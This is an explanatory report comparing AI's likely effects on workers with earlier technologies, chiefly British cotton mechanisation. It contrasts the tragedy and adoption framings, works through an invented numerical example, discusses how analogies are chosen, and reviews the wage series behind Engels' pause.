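# Historical comparisons for AI's effect on workers: stories of loss and stories of successful adoption

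## Two ways of telling the history of technology and work

People who debate what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs and pay often compare it with earlier technologies, such as the power loom, electricity, the tractor, the automatic telephone exchange or the cash machine, and ask what happened to the workers whose tasks those technologies took over. According to *The past and future of work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023), historians rarely join these debates, and most of the economists and technologists who do so have limited knowledge of how earlier changes went. Most of the comparisons are stories of either loss or successful adoption, and the same events can support either.

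British cotton between about 1780 and 1830 is one example. Figures collected in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) show that spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795, with power-assisted machines. Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution* estimates that a standard piece of printing cloth fell from 49 shillings in the early 1780s to just under 10 shillings in the late 1820s, adjusted for general price changes. Cheaper yarn accounts for nearly all of the drop. Imports of raw cotton, a rough measure of mill output, rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s.

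The hand trades that had made the cloth did not survive mechanisation. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes a period in which "poverty accompanied progress". In this account, spinning at home employed most of the country's women by 1770, and its collapse brought the first large-scale technological unemployment, meaning that machines replaced labour faster than other work appeared. Handloom weavers, who usually worked at home, prospered for a while on the cheap yarn, but by the middle of the nineteenth century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as they did.

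One way of telling this history, which this report calls the tragedy framing, follows the people whom a technology harmed, who often did not live to share its gains. (This label and "adoption framing" below are for convenience, and no school of historians uses either.) Writers who take this view usually accept that living standards eventually rose, but they care about when and for whom. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, who accept that wages eventually caught up with productivity in the Industrial Revolution but add that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working life. A May brief from MIT's Stone Center (2026), which draws on Acemoglu and Johnson's research, describes how cotton grew from about 1% of Britain's national income in the early 1780s to at least 7% by 1813, while handloom weavers went from earning twice a factory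 worker's wage to earning a quarter less by 1820. The Stone Center's lesson for AI is that workers gain from a technology if it creates new tasks for them or new demand in related industries, and if they have enough bargaining power to claim a share. The journalist Brian Merchant takes a harder line. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, and Merchant sees the same power struggle in AI, with bosses using new machines as leverage over workers.

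The history of cotton weaving is a little more complicated than the Stone Center's account. In 1820 only about 11,000 people wove in factories, compared with some 240,000 at handlooms. Harley finds no technical improvement in weaving before the 1820s. He attributes the earlier fall in weavers' pay to workers from other trades crowding into handloom weaving and to the disruption of exports during the Napoleonic Wars. On that reading, the power loom destroyed a trade that was already in trouble, which matters when the weavers' losses are used to measure what a machine can do.

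The adoption framing tells the same history through gradual spread, cheaper goods, new jobs and higher living standards in the long run. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that history is a reminder that technology makes lives better, not worse. Higgins (2026), in *Don’t Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, writes that a century and a half ago most people did back-breaking farm work ten hours a day. Modern methods removed most of that labour, Higgins argues, without causing widespread unemployment, and few people miss the old life. Dawson, in *Who’s Afraid of AI?*, an October 2026 article for the Foundation for Economic Education, borrows Milton and Rose Friedman's argument that inventions that replace servants do most for people who never had any. In their example, plumbing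 would have done little for the rich of ancient Greece, who had servants to carry water. The argument is strong for cotton, because everyone who wore clothes gained when the price of cloth fell by four-fifths, and they far outnumbered the weavers.

Weavers also benefited from cheaper cloth, but only a little, because clothing was a small part of what families spent, as Acemoglu and Johnson point out. If a family spent a tenth of its income on cloth, a price cut of four-fifths would save it 8% of its income, far too little to make up for losing half its earnings.

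Neither framing is new. In a speech to Parliament in 1819, the economist David Ricardo said that machines did not reduce the demand for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting that view. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, though they acknowledge that other scholars read the chapter as still hopeful about the long run.

### Terms

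In the economics of automation, displacement means that machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do, and reinstatement means the creation of new tasks in which people find work. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attribute the slow growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

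Displacement in a trade does not have to mean fewer jobs in it. If a machine halves the labour that goes into a yard of cloth, the price falls and people buy more cloth. The trade then needs more workers than before, in tasks the machine cannot do, if sales more than double, and fewer if sales rise by less than that. The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price, which differs between products and can change as a market becomes saturated. Lower prices also leave buyers with money to spend elsewhere, so other industries may hire. Economists who expect automation to be good for workers often rely on these two effects, whether or not automation also creates new tasks.

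The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. It can fall while pay rises, if owners' income rises faster. Automation tends to push it down, and new tasks that need people push it up.

Incumbents are workers already in a trade when a new technology arrives. Entrants are younger workers who start their careers afterwards and can choose a trade with that technology in mind. A 40-year-old weaver in 1815 was an incumbent, and his daughter who went to work in a mill in 1830 was an entrant. A history that follows her will read quite differently from one that follows him.

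A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use and that prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. The power loom was not one, because it did one job in one industry. Which workers count as incumbents depends heavily on whether AI is more like the loom or more like electricity, and so does much of the argument over which comparisons to choose.

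### A worked example

Suppose an economy has 10,000 workers who each earn 100. A new machine takes over the main task of 1,000 of them, and their pay drops to 50. The other 9,000 benefit from cheaper materials and busier trades, and their pay rises to 110. Total pay rises from 1,000,000 to 1,040,000, so the average worker now earns 104. An economist who reports that average pay rose by 4% and a historian who reports that one worker in ten lost half their income are both right. The figures are invented, but one in ten is a plausible share, since Allen estimates that about one British man in ten was weaving cotton in the early nineteenth century.

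Thirty years later, the 1,000 have retired or died, and entrants earn 130. Anyone who compares the two dates will find that pay rose 30% and nobody lost, because the workers who did lose have left the workforce. But a worker who was thirty when the machine came and earned 50 until the age of sixty lost 1,500 in wages, or fifteen years of the old wage, and the entrants' higher pay does not make up for that loss.

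The example also shows that the gainers could have compensated the losers. The 9,000 gained a total of 90,000 a year, and the 1,000 lost 50,000. If each gainer had given up about 5.6 of their extra 10, the losers would have been back at 100 and the gainers would still have had a little over 104. The machine produced enough to leave everybody better off, but the transfer would have required a law or a bargain.

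The example has so far left out owners. If the economy's output was worth 2,000,000 before the machine and 2,600,000 after it, the labour share falls from 50% to 40% even though average pay has gone up. Owners' income rises by 560,000, about eleven times the combined loss of the 1,000 workers. A reader who knew only the labour share would think that workers as a whole had done badly, even though most of them got a raise.

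### Five questions

Much of the quarrel between the two framings comes from treating five questions as one.

| Question | Answer in the example | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did total employment fall? | No, 10,000 before and after | Censuses and national employment counts |
| Did average pay fall? | No, it rose from 100 to 104 | National wage series, with a price index |
| Did the incumbents lose? | 1,000 lost half their pay; 9,000 gained a tenth | Case histories of single trades; records that follow the same people over time |
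| Did anyone compensate the losers? | Only if someone arranged a transfer | Laws, relief payments, union agreements |
| Did their children gain? | Entrants earned 130, but the example leaves open whose children they were | Records that link parents to children |

Higgins's point about farming, that the country found work for everyone, answers only the question about total employment. It doesn't show what the farmhands who left the land went on to earn. Judged by jobs alone, the British cotton trade was thriving in the early nineteenth century. By Acemoglu and Johnson's count, employment in the industry doubled from 168,000 in 1788 to 336,000 in 1820, and Britain as a whole had no mass unemployment. Yet between 1806 and 1820 the real pay of handloom weavers more than halved, even as their numbers grew.

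Average pay is hard to measure because it has to be adjusted for prices to give a real wage, and the result depends on which prices the researcher uses. It also depends on which workers are included. In the example, average pay fell by half in the displaced trade while it rose in the country as a whole. Economic historians argue over Engels' pause, a period in Britain from roughly 1790 to 1840 when output per worker is said to have risen while real wages hardly did. If the pause happened, then for a couple of generations even average pay gives the adoption framing little support.

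Whether the incumbents lost depends on the starting date, and the weavers are an awkward case for both sides. Allen finds that around 1770 they earned about as much as a building labourer. Machine spinning then made yarn so plentiful that weavers became scarce, and their pay rose to double or triple a labourer's. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that weavers lost about three-quarters of their real earnings between that peak, around 1800, and 1820. Measured from 1770 the loss is smaller, because much of the pay they lost to a later machine was a gain from machine spinning. It seems fair to count the whole fall as a loss to the people who lived through it, since they had taken up the trade and raised families on the higher wage, but less fair to treat the peak as the normal pay of a world without machines.

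How the children of the 1,000 fared is easy to confuse with how entrants fared in general. In the example, entrants average 130, but the children of the 1,000 could be earning 130 like everyone else, or 100 while the rest earn a little over 133. Researchers can distinguish these cases only with linked records, which join census or administrative files to follow the same person or family. Few such records exist for the early Industrial Revolution.

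Other sources give less direct evidence on the five questions. Patents and lists of occupations show which new tasks appeared, but not whether displaced workers got to do them. Adoption records show how fast a machine spread, and so how long incumbents had to retrain, move or retire. An economic model can show what would follow if machines did nearly everything, a case with no historical record. The employment data on AI cover only a few years, which is enough to look for early damage to incumbents or to people seeking a first job, but far too few to learn anything about their children.

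## How past technologies are chosen as comparisons for AI

People often argue about the past as a substitute for arguing about the future, Sarah O'Connor (2026) wrote in a June *Financial Times* column on why the Industrial Revolution still divides them. In debates about AI and jobs, people often settle on a conclusion when they choose a comparison, before they have looked at much evidence. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes three comparisons. Compared with nuclear technology, AI seems to need containment, outside audits and export controls. Compared with the Industrial Revolution, it looks like a source of long-run growth with a painful start, so the remedies are retraining and wage insurance. Compared with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, it looks like another change of a kind people have already lived through. Makrehchi thinks all three comparisons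 hold at once, which may be right, but they differ greatly in how many workers they imply would lose out.

### The main comparisons

Some people use electricity to argue that AI will bring change slowly, and others to argue that it will bring change quickly. In *Will AI Replace Workers?*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) carries in translation, Acemoglu argues that AI will change work slowly. Electricity took decades to spread, and several studies of firms that adopted AI have found no significant rise in productivity. Acemoglu expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. At a public event described in Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, Sanjog Misra says that getting from the light bulb to the electric car took a long time, and that AI is making the same progress in a fraction of that time.

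Farm machinery is the favourite comparison in stories of successful adoption. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, a pseudonymous November newsletter by Polemic Paine (2026), replies to an Anthropic employee who expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable. About nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Polemic Paine argues that a farmer of 1790 who knew this would have expected mass idleness, because he could not have pictured dog groomers or iPhone repairers. Computational History's *Hooray, Post-Fordism Is Finally Here* gives a similar account of the mechanical thresher, in which displaced farm workers moved to better-paid railroad jobs.

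Writers who present AI's effect on workers as a tragedy usually compare it to the mechanisation of textiles. According to HOLO's *Journalist Turns to Industrial Revolution to Gauge AI’s Labour Disruptions* (2025), the journalist Andrew Singer blames power looms for halving English cottage weavers' wages in five years. If Singer means the fall before 1820, Harley's evidence counts against that explanation too. Singer still ends hopefully, suggesting that AI, if handled well, could restore the middle-skill jobs lost to computers.

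The economist James Bessen popularized the cash machine as a comparison by pointing out that the number of American bank tellers kept rising for years after banks installed the machines. Equitable Growth's post *Technological Progress Anxiety* compares workers to horses, asking whether a "peak human" could follow the "peak horse" now that machines are substituting for mental as well as physical labor.

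| Technology | Who uses it | What they conclude about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | Acemoglu and Johnson; Schneider and Vipond | Machines can end a huge occupation without giving its workers new jobs, so policy matters |
| Power loom | Singer; the Stone Center | Output can soar while pay in a trade collapses |
| Electricity | Acemoglu; Misra | Acemoglu: change will be slow. Misra: it is already much faster than electricity was |
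| Tractor and thresher | Higgins; Polemic Paine; Computational History | A country can lose nearly all its farm jobs and still find work for everyone |
| Telephone switching | Schneider and Vipond | Incumbents can be out of work or on lower pay for years, even if the economy adapts |
| Cash machines | Bessen | Automating a main task can leave more people in the job |
| Computers and the internet | Joel Mokyr; Makrehchi | AI continues a familiar series of useful tools |
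| The horse | Equitable Growth | Human work itself could lose its value |

People who compare AI to past technologies tend to judge each one by a different measure, such as total jobs for the tractor and weavers' pay for the power loom. The tractor looks less benign when judged by its effect on farm people. In the 1930s, some economists feared that it was pushing them into cities that had no work for them.

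### Reasons for a choice

Some writers explain why their comparison is a good one. At the Chicago event, the economist Erik Hurst suggested asking four questions about any disruptive technology: whether it complements workers or substitutes for them, whether displaced workers' skills transfer to other jobs, what makes it hard to move, such as retraining time or the cost of relocating, and how fast the change happens. In his account, the tractor did less lasting damage than it might have because farmhands could learn most factory work and factories were hiring when farms shed workers. Workers in American manufacturing have fared much worse over the past 25 years. Hurst said about two million men left the workforce because no neighbouring industry could absorb them.

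The first question is hard to answer for AI, since a tool that helps an accountant this year may do the accounts next year. Hurst and Misra both treat speed as the most worrying difference. Speed matters because most adjustment happens as people retire and new entrants choose other careers, which takes about forty years. A trade can shrink without many dismissals if a technology spreads over that long, but if it spreads over five years, existing workers bear nearly all of the loss.

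The number of tasks a machine takes over at once also matters, because displaced workers need other jobs to move into. Tractors didn't do factory work, so farmhands could still find jobs in factories. If AI takes over bookkeeping, translation and customer service within the same few years, retraining as a translator won't help a bookkeeper. This is a reason to distrust comparisons with machines that did one job, such as the power loom, unless AI turns out to be good at fewer jobs than its developers expect.

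Other writers choose a case for its politics. In the podcast by Bateman and Merchant, for example, Merchant chooses the Luddites, and a power struggle between bosses and workers can happen even when the machine isn't very good. Makrehchi also thinks that outcomes depend less on what a technology can do than on the institutions around it. If so, nineteenth-century Britain is a doubtful guide to countries with unemployment insurance and mass education, even if its machines closely resemble AI.

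### The case for the Industrial Revolution

Schneider and Vipond give the fullest argument for one comparison over the rest. In *The past and future of work*, they review popular books on automation and find that most have a short historical chapter, usually straight after the introduction. These chapters nearly always describe thousands of years of poverty, then a burst of British inventions in the late 1700s, cheaper goods, some lost jobs, and an improvement for most people by the middle of the nineteenth century. Schneider and Vipond call them "almost invariably superficial" because they leave out how workers, families and towns adapted. In an earlier version of the paper, they blame simplistic histories for an "overly optimistic view" of how past shocks turned out.

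Schneider and Vipond find even less history in official reports. Britain's Future of Work Commission said in 2017 that the past is almost always the best guide to the future, but covered economic history since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, judged a large fall in employment unlikely, partly because earlier technological revolutions had added jobs on balance. Schneider and Vipond contrast this with the financial crisis of 2007–09, when President Obama cited Christina Romer's and Ben Bernanke's knowledge of the Great Depression as a reason for giving them top economic posts.

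They think the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, may be the only precedent of the right size, because it may have displaced workers on a scale that nothing since has matched. They argue that an economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and modern statistical methods could not have predicted the following century, and that a researcher today who studies only the past fifty years may be in the same position. They also think the kind of change is similar, because textile machinery and other machines of the period replaced human muscle and dexterity, and AI's developers want to replace human thinking. The digital technologies of the late twentieth century, such as the personal computer, mostly assisted workers. Schneider has also told OsloMet, the Norwegian university where he works, that the period might be a good analogue for the next 30 years.

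The argument about superficial chapters is convincing, and readers of these books will recognise the description. The argument about scale assumes that displacement was that large and that AI will do what its developers intend. On the first assumption, Schneider and Vipond acknowledge that comprehensive counts of occupations barely exist before the mid-nineteenth century. If both assumptions hold, the Industrial Revolution is the best comparison available, but a single precedent is a weak basis for a forecast. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts has concluded that the Industrial Revolution is not a template for AI.

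### Two centuries of worry

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) collects past warnings about machines and traces how they turned out. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills that would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". A few years earlier Sir James Steuart thought machines would cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only temporarily. The argument in Ricardo's 1821 chapter depended on employers paying for machines out of the same fund as wages, so that spending more on machines left less for wages.

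The worry faded from mainstream economics later in the century as living standards rose, then came back in the Depression. In 1935 Ewan Clague, later head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, expected machines and tractors to displace workers faster than other employers could absorb them. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, answered in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines and blamed a failure of the price system. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader's forecast that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's workforce could produce everything people wanted, which turned out to be far from true.

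In their own summary for the LSE Business Review, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth describe the record as one of rising living standards and "largely failed predictions". They argue that new products bring occupations nobody can foresee, and that comparative advantage will leave most people with useful work. But they accept that displaced workers bore costs, and they think governments may need to supplement some people's wages this time. They also point out that nineteenth-century machines could not reason, compare or make snap decisions, and write that it "seems frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different.

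Past false alarms about mass unemployment are a reason to be suspicious of new predictions, but they don't show that the next machine will resemble the earlier ones. The people who raised the alarms were also sometimes right about who would suffer. Clague said that age and death would in time remove the surplus of older workers, which would appear as a recovery in the national unemployment rate.

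Schneider and Vipond reject the view of unemployment in Mokyr and colleagues' 2015 paper, citing hand spinners and telephone operators as cases of large, long-lasting job loss. They disagree partly because economists define technological unemployment differently. Some use the term only when the national unemployment rate changes, while others use it whenever a machine destroys jobs, even if different people get new ones. Mokyr and colleagues have the stronger case under the first definition for most periods, though the figures for the early Industrial Revolution are too poor to be sure. But their own account of weavers and frame knitters describes the kind of job loss that Schneider and Vipond mean, which fits the second definition.

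Mokyr shared the Nobel prize in economics in October 2025, and his comparisons for AI since then have been mild. He likened it to the computer of the 1950s and 1960s and the personal computer of the 1980s and 1990s, and called it "a very convenient tool", in remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* reprinted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). A month later, he did not include AI among the three existential dangers he named to the newsletter Aventine (2025). The slides for his Nobel lecture that December, by Mokyr (2025), present AI mainly as an aid to science and list institutions as a concern. In November 2026, he called the investment in AI "something of a speculative bubble" on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't*. He still wants innovation to speed up, because ageing populations and climate change are urgent problems.

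Mokyr gave the condition for this optimism in an interview just after the prize, Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*. He said past technological change was slow enough for institutions to adjust, but if it is very quick, "societies could be in trouble". The computer, which took decades to reach most desks, is a reassuring precedent only if AI spreads at a similar pace. Mokyr also said that some people always lose and that little can be done about it beyond training people to switch tasks, a narrower remedy than the income support he and his co-authors proposed in 2015.

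### Selection errors

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 essay, is the most candid example of choosing the case after the conclusion. It responds to "AI as Normal Technology", in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will resemble earlier technologies. The author accepts that premise but argues that the largest of those technologies made most of the people who lived through their arrival worse off. Farming brought poorer diets and more disease for some ten thousand years, and industry brought deadly towns and dangerous factories for about a hundred. The author admits that these two cases can't test the thesis because they inspired it, and so asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. ChatGPT listed farming, writing, iron, fossil-fuelled industry, and electricity together with computing.

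The author next asked ChatGPT about the near-term impact of each of the five technologies, and it listed benefits such as more people per acre, memory outside the brain, and cheap strong tools. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been a net loss for most people affected in the near term, and ChatGPT made a case against all five. In a footnote, the author calls this an "admittedly leading question" and adds that ChatGPT knew the author's earlier work, which biased the answers further. The five cases therefore carry almost no weight as evidence. Some details are also wrong. The author writes that over a third of the British population was in factories in 1840, but inspectors counted roughly 420,000 textile mill workers in the whole United Kingdom in 1839, when Great Britain alone had about 18 million people.

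Writers who are optimistic about AI also choose comparisons that fit what they already believe, and they seldom admit it. One exception is *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), a post from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours innovation. The writer says that most people believe what they want to believe, "Probably including me", and then argues against the claim that British workers waited more than half a century to benefit from the Industrial Revolution.

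The small number of cases would be a problem even if everyone chose them honestly. Suppose that only one great technological transformation in four leaves most of the people living through it worse off. Two bad ones in a row would still happen one time in sixteen, and one time in four if the true rate were one in two. So farming and industry together reveal little about the odds for AI. Adding writing or iron does not help much, because the evidence on how ordinary people fared is thin and the cases are not independent. The essay acknowledges the small number of cases but still sees a trend in the length of the bad periods, from ten thousand years to about a hundred, and guesses that AI's will be shorter again. Two points are too few to support that prediction. Optimists who say that new jobs have always appeared are relying on few cases too, since industrial economies have existed for only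 about 250 years and many of the technologies arrived in overlapping waves.

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, or how often something happened in similar cases, and then adjust it. The reference-class problem is that somebody has to decide which cases are similar. The 2026 essay counts technological revolutions, though its author wonders whether the arrival of a smarter species would be a better class. Mokyr and colleagues in effect count warnings and get a very low rate of disaster. Schneider and Vipond count occupations that machines destroyed, where the rate of harm to incumbent workers is high. A podcast speaker in Slow Boring's *Will AI Take Your Job* complains that economists rely too heavily on 250 years of industrial history and neglect the rest of the human past. None of these classes is wrong in itself, but they suit different questions, so a rate from one cannot settle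 an argument about another.

Judging machinery's effects by the eventual outcome is the mistake that has most shaped Ricardo's reputation. A speaker on The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) says that Ricardo's prediction did not come true, but also mentions that Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo's reasoning in 1989. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth call Ricardo "terribly wrong" about the overall demand for labour, yet earlier in the same paper they say he expected that demand to rise in the long run. In a newsletter primer, the economist Paul Krugman writes that Ricardo was clearly too pessimistic about the very long run but may have been right about the early nineteenth century. Ricardo's actual claim, that machinery is "often very injurious" to labourers, looks fairly good if judged from 1830, though false if judged from 1900.

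Histories of the cash machine can make the same error over a shorter period. Bessen found that the machines cut the number of tellers in a typical urban branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and teller numbers rose slightly. A history that ends around 2010 is therefore a story of successful adoption. Since then, customers have moved to mobile banking, branches have closed, and teller employment has dropped sharply. Polemic Paine's comparison of 1790 with today has the opposite fault because, as in the worked example, most of the losers died long before the second date.

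Gaps in the records affect which comparisons people consider. Women who spun by hand are the clearest case. Schneider and Vipond estimate that hand spinners made up as much as a tenth of the British population in 1770, and report that little new work replaced spinning and that the loss lasted at least into the 1830s. The economic historian J. H. Clapham wrote in 1926 that other rural jobs had made up for the loss, but gave no evidence. Later writers on British living standards concentrated on male unemployment. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth name handloom weavers and frame knitters as the cottage workers whose trades factories destroyed, but do not mention spinners. As a result, weavers became the standard example of workers harmed by the Industrial Revolution, although spinning had employed far more people. A debate based on men's wages and trades will underestimate how many people the machines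 displaced and miss the effects on households that lost a second income.

### Listing likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed that people who draw historical comparisons first separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed. They should then write down the comparisons that come to mind, including those opponents will use, and list how each is like the present and how it differs. This is meant to keep a vivid comparison from dominating their judgment. One of the book's cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials thought of the deadly influenza of 1918 and had more than 40 million people vaccinated against an epidemic that never came. A list of differences could have begun with antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 did not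 have.

Here is the method applied to the power loom and to electricity.

| Comparison | Likenesses to AI | Differences from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power loom | It did the central task of a skilled trade. Owners used it to save on wages. Buyers gained from a cheaper product. | It did one task in one industry. It replaced hands, not judgement. Weavers worked in a country with very little public support for people out of work. |
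| Electricity | Nearly every industry had a use for it. Firms had to reorganise before they gained much. It made new products possible. | It needed power stations, wiring and new motors, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. It supplied power to machines and did not make decisions. |

The loom column is most useful for showing how far pay can fall when a machine does the main thing a worker is paid for. It is a poor guide to how many trades AI will reach. Electricity is a better guide to that, and perhaps to how long firms need to reorganise, but it is of little use for understanding direct substitution, because machines driven by electric motors usually still needed an operator. AI could replace workers as directly as the loom did and reach as many trades as electricity, a combination found in neither precedent.

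Neustadt and May's method does not weigh the items it lists. Someone who wants to compare AI to electricity can find ten likenesses and three differences, but one of those differences may matter more than all the other items. Hurst's questions help identify the differences that affect workers. For both the loom and electricity, the most important entry is whether displaced workers had other jobs within reach. For AI, that entry belongs under "unclear".

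## National wage and employment figures from the Industrial Revolution

Economic historians have argued for more than a century about whether British workers gained during the Industrial Revolution. If wages stood still for fifty years while output grew, a technology can make a country richer while most of its workers wait a lifetime to benefit. If wages roughly kept up, the harm was mostly confined to particular trades. Nobody collected national wage statistics at the time, so the answer depends on historians' later estimates, which disagree.

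### How historians build a wage series

Most series begin with day wages, taken from old account books that record what an employer paid a labourer or a carpenter. Historians average these payments for each year, multiply by an estimated number of working days to get a yearly income, and divide by the cost of a basket of goods to get a real wage. Each step involves some guesswork.

The wage records are sparser than the finished series make them look. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used the wages of building workers. Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2025), in *Predictive Modeling the Past*, call his dataset the largest of its kind they know of for any country, but after they removed duplicates it held 9,591 day wages for labourers, or about thirteen a year. One of the sparse periods is the middle of the eighteenth century, which is needed as a baseline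 for the Industrial Revolution. Historians usually fill the gaps by fitting one regression to the whole period. With so few observations, the result can reflect quirks of the surviving records more than the country's wages.

Paker and colleagues train a machine-learning model on later years, where records are better, and use it to predict wages in earlier ones, checking each prediction against wages the model has not yet seen. In a version revised in February 2026, they report standard errors 60% smaller than those of the usual method and predictions 26% more accurate. Their estimates differ from the Bank of England's standard series by more than 10% in some decades, though the widest gap, 23%, is for craftsmen in the 1330s. They also find that the gap in real incomes between English regions did not close until after 1800, so a national average for the period depends heavily on how many people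 lived in each region. The method improves only the money wages, which Paker and colleagues still divide by the Bank of England's price index, so it does not settle the disputes about prices.

A common basket for measuring the cost of living, designed by Robert Allen, gives an adult 234 kg of bread a year, 26 kg of meat, 182 litres of beer and 5 metres of linen, plus a few other foods, soap, lighting, fuel and a small allowance for rent. Bread supplies well over half of the calories, so the basket's cost depends heavily on the price of grain. Historians also disagree about which price records to trust. Clark's figures for house rents come from new lettings, while those of Charles Feinstein, another economic historian, come from the assessed value of all housing. The two series rise by almost the same amount between 1770 and 1860, but Clark's rises much earlier, so they show different increases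 when measured from 1800.

The number of days worked is the least certain step in estimating annual income. Historians have usually assumed 250 a year, equivalent to a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. Humphries and Weisdorf (2016), in *Unreal Wages?*, cite evidence that the medieval working year was sometimes as short as 165 days and the early industrial one as long as 330. If a labourer worked 330 days, the usual assumption understates his annual income by about a quarter.

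### Engels' pause

The most influential account of the period is Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). He named it after Friedrich Engels, whose *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) described industrialists growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen put together the most widely used estimates and found that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%.

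From 1760 to 1800, output per worker grew 0.26% a year and the real wage grew 0.39%. The worst period for wages was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63% a year but the real wage did not grow. From 1830 to 1860, the real wage began to rise again, by 0.86% a year, while output per worker grew 1.12%. After 1860, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, at 1.61% a year against 1.03%.

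Allen explains this through the supply of capital. In his model, better technology has the same effect as adding workers, all of whom needed equipment and, as towns grew, housing and streets. It was hard to make do with less capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap capital for labour when their relative price changes, at about 0.2 for 1810, so a 10% change in relative prices altered the mix by only 2%. When productivity growth sped up after 1800, capital became scarce and the rate of profit doubled.

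Household budgets from the time indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment had to come from property owners. Capitalists saved roughly 20% of their income and landowners 14%. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the mid-nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then rose along with productivity. Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace with productivity earlier, because owners would have saved too little to finance this growth.

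He tested the explanation by changing the historical conditions in the model. Without faster productivity growth, the model economy had no growth and no rise in inequality. Without population growth, wages rose almost as fast as output, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. Population growth can't be the whole cause, though, since the workforce grew just as fast after 1860 and wages rose anyway.

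The model reproduces the timing of the pause even though Allen fitted it only to the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, which counts in its favour. It is less help in deciding whether the wage figures are right, because Allen reports that it works almost as well when he refits it to Clark's more optimistic figures. His claim that the pause was unavoidable also assumes that only property owners could have supplied the savings. The model does not include, for example, a government that taxed and invested.

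### Pessimists and optimists

The wage figures behind the pause come from Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which estimated the earnings of male and female manual workers. Feinstein went further than most by adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependants per worker, and the costs of living in towns. After these adjustments, he estimated that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

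Clark thinks workers did much better. He uses a different price index and estimates that national income per person grew by 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with the usual estimate of 73%. Faster wage growth and slower output growth together make workers the main winners. Allen objects that the low growth figure depends on Clark's view that people evaded far more income tax around 1801 than earlier scholars thought. Clark bases this view on the rents of newly let property, which are higher than the average rent during inflation. The low figure would also mean that all the productivity growth of the Industrial Revolution took place in textiles, although studies have also found growth in iron, canals, shipping and farming.

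Allen's *Pessimism preserved* (2007) combined what he judged the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's price indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. Allen is not neutral, since his own theory depends on a pause in real wage growth, but he accepts some of Clark's price data as improvements. He also points out that even Clark's series shows a milder pause.

Humphries and Weisdorf avoid guessing how many days people worked by using records of yearly contracts, which many farm and domestic workers had. These contracts paid some cash plus board and lodging. Humphries and Weisdorf value the board and lodging with Allen's basket and add it to the cash to get a yearly income. Dividing this income by the day wage, they estimate that a casual worker would have had to work about 100 days a year to earn as much after the Black Death, and 325 in the industrial period. In their estimates,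 real incomes rise continuously from about 1650. The published version of *Unreal wages?* (2018) concludes that earlier estimates understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution, and that the recent worldwide fall in labour's share is within the historical range.

This works only if men could move fairly freely between yearly and daily work, so that the two paid about the same. There is evidence that men did move between them, but yearly servants were often young and unmarried, and they may have accepted a lower wage in return for security.

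These are the estimates of real wage growth from 1780 to 1840, as Crafts collects them in the paper discussed below:

| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Output per worker rose by about 38% over the same years, on the newest estimates. Depending on the row of the table, wages fell well behind that growth, nearly matched it or exceeded it.

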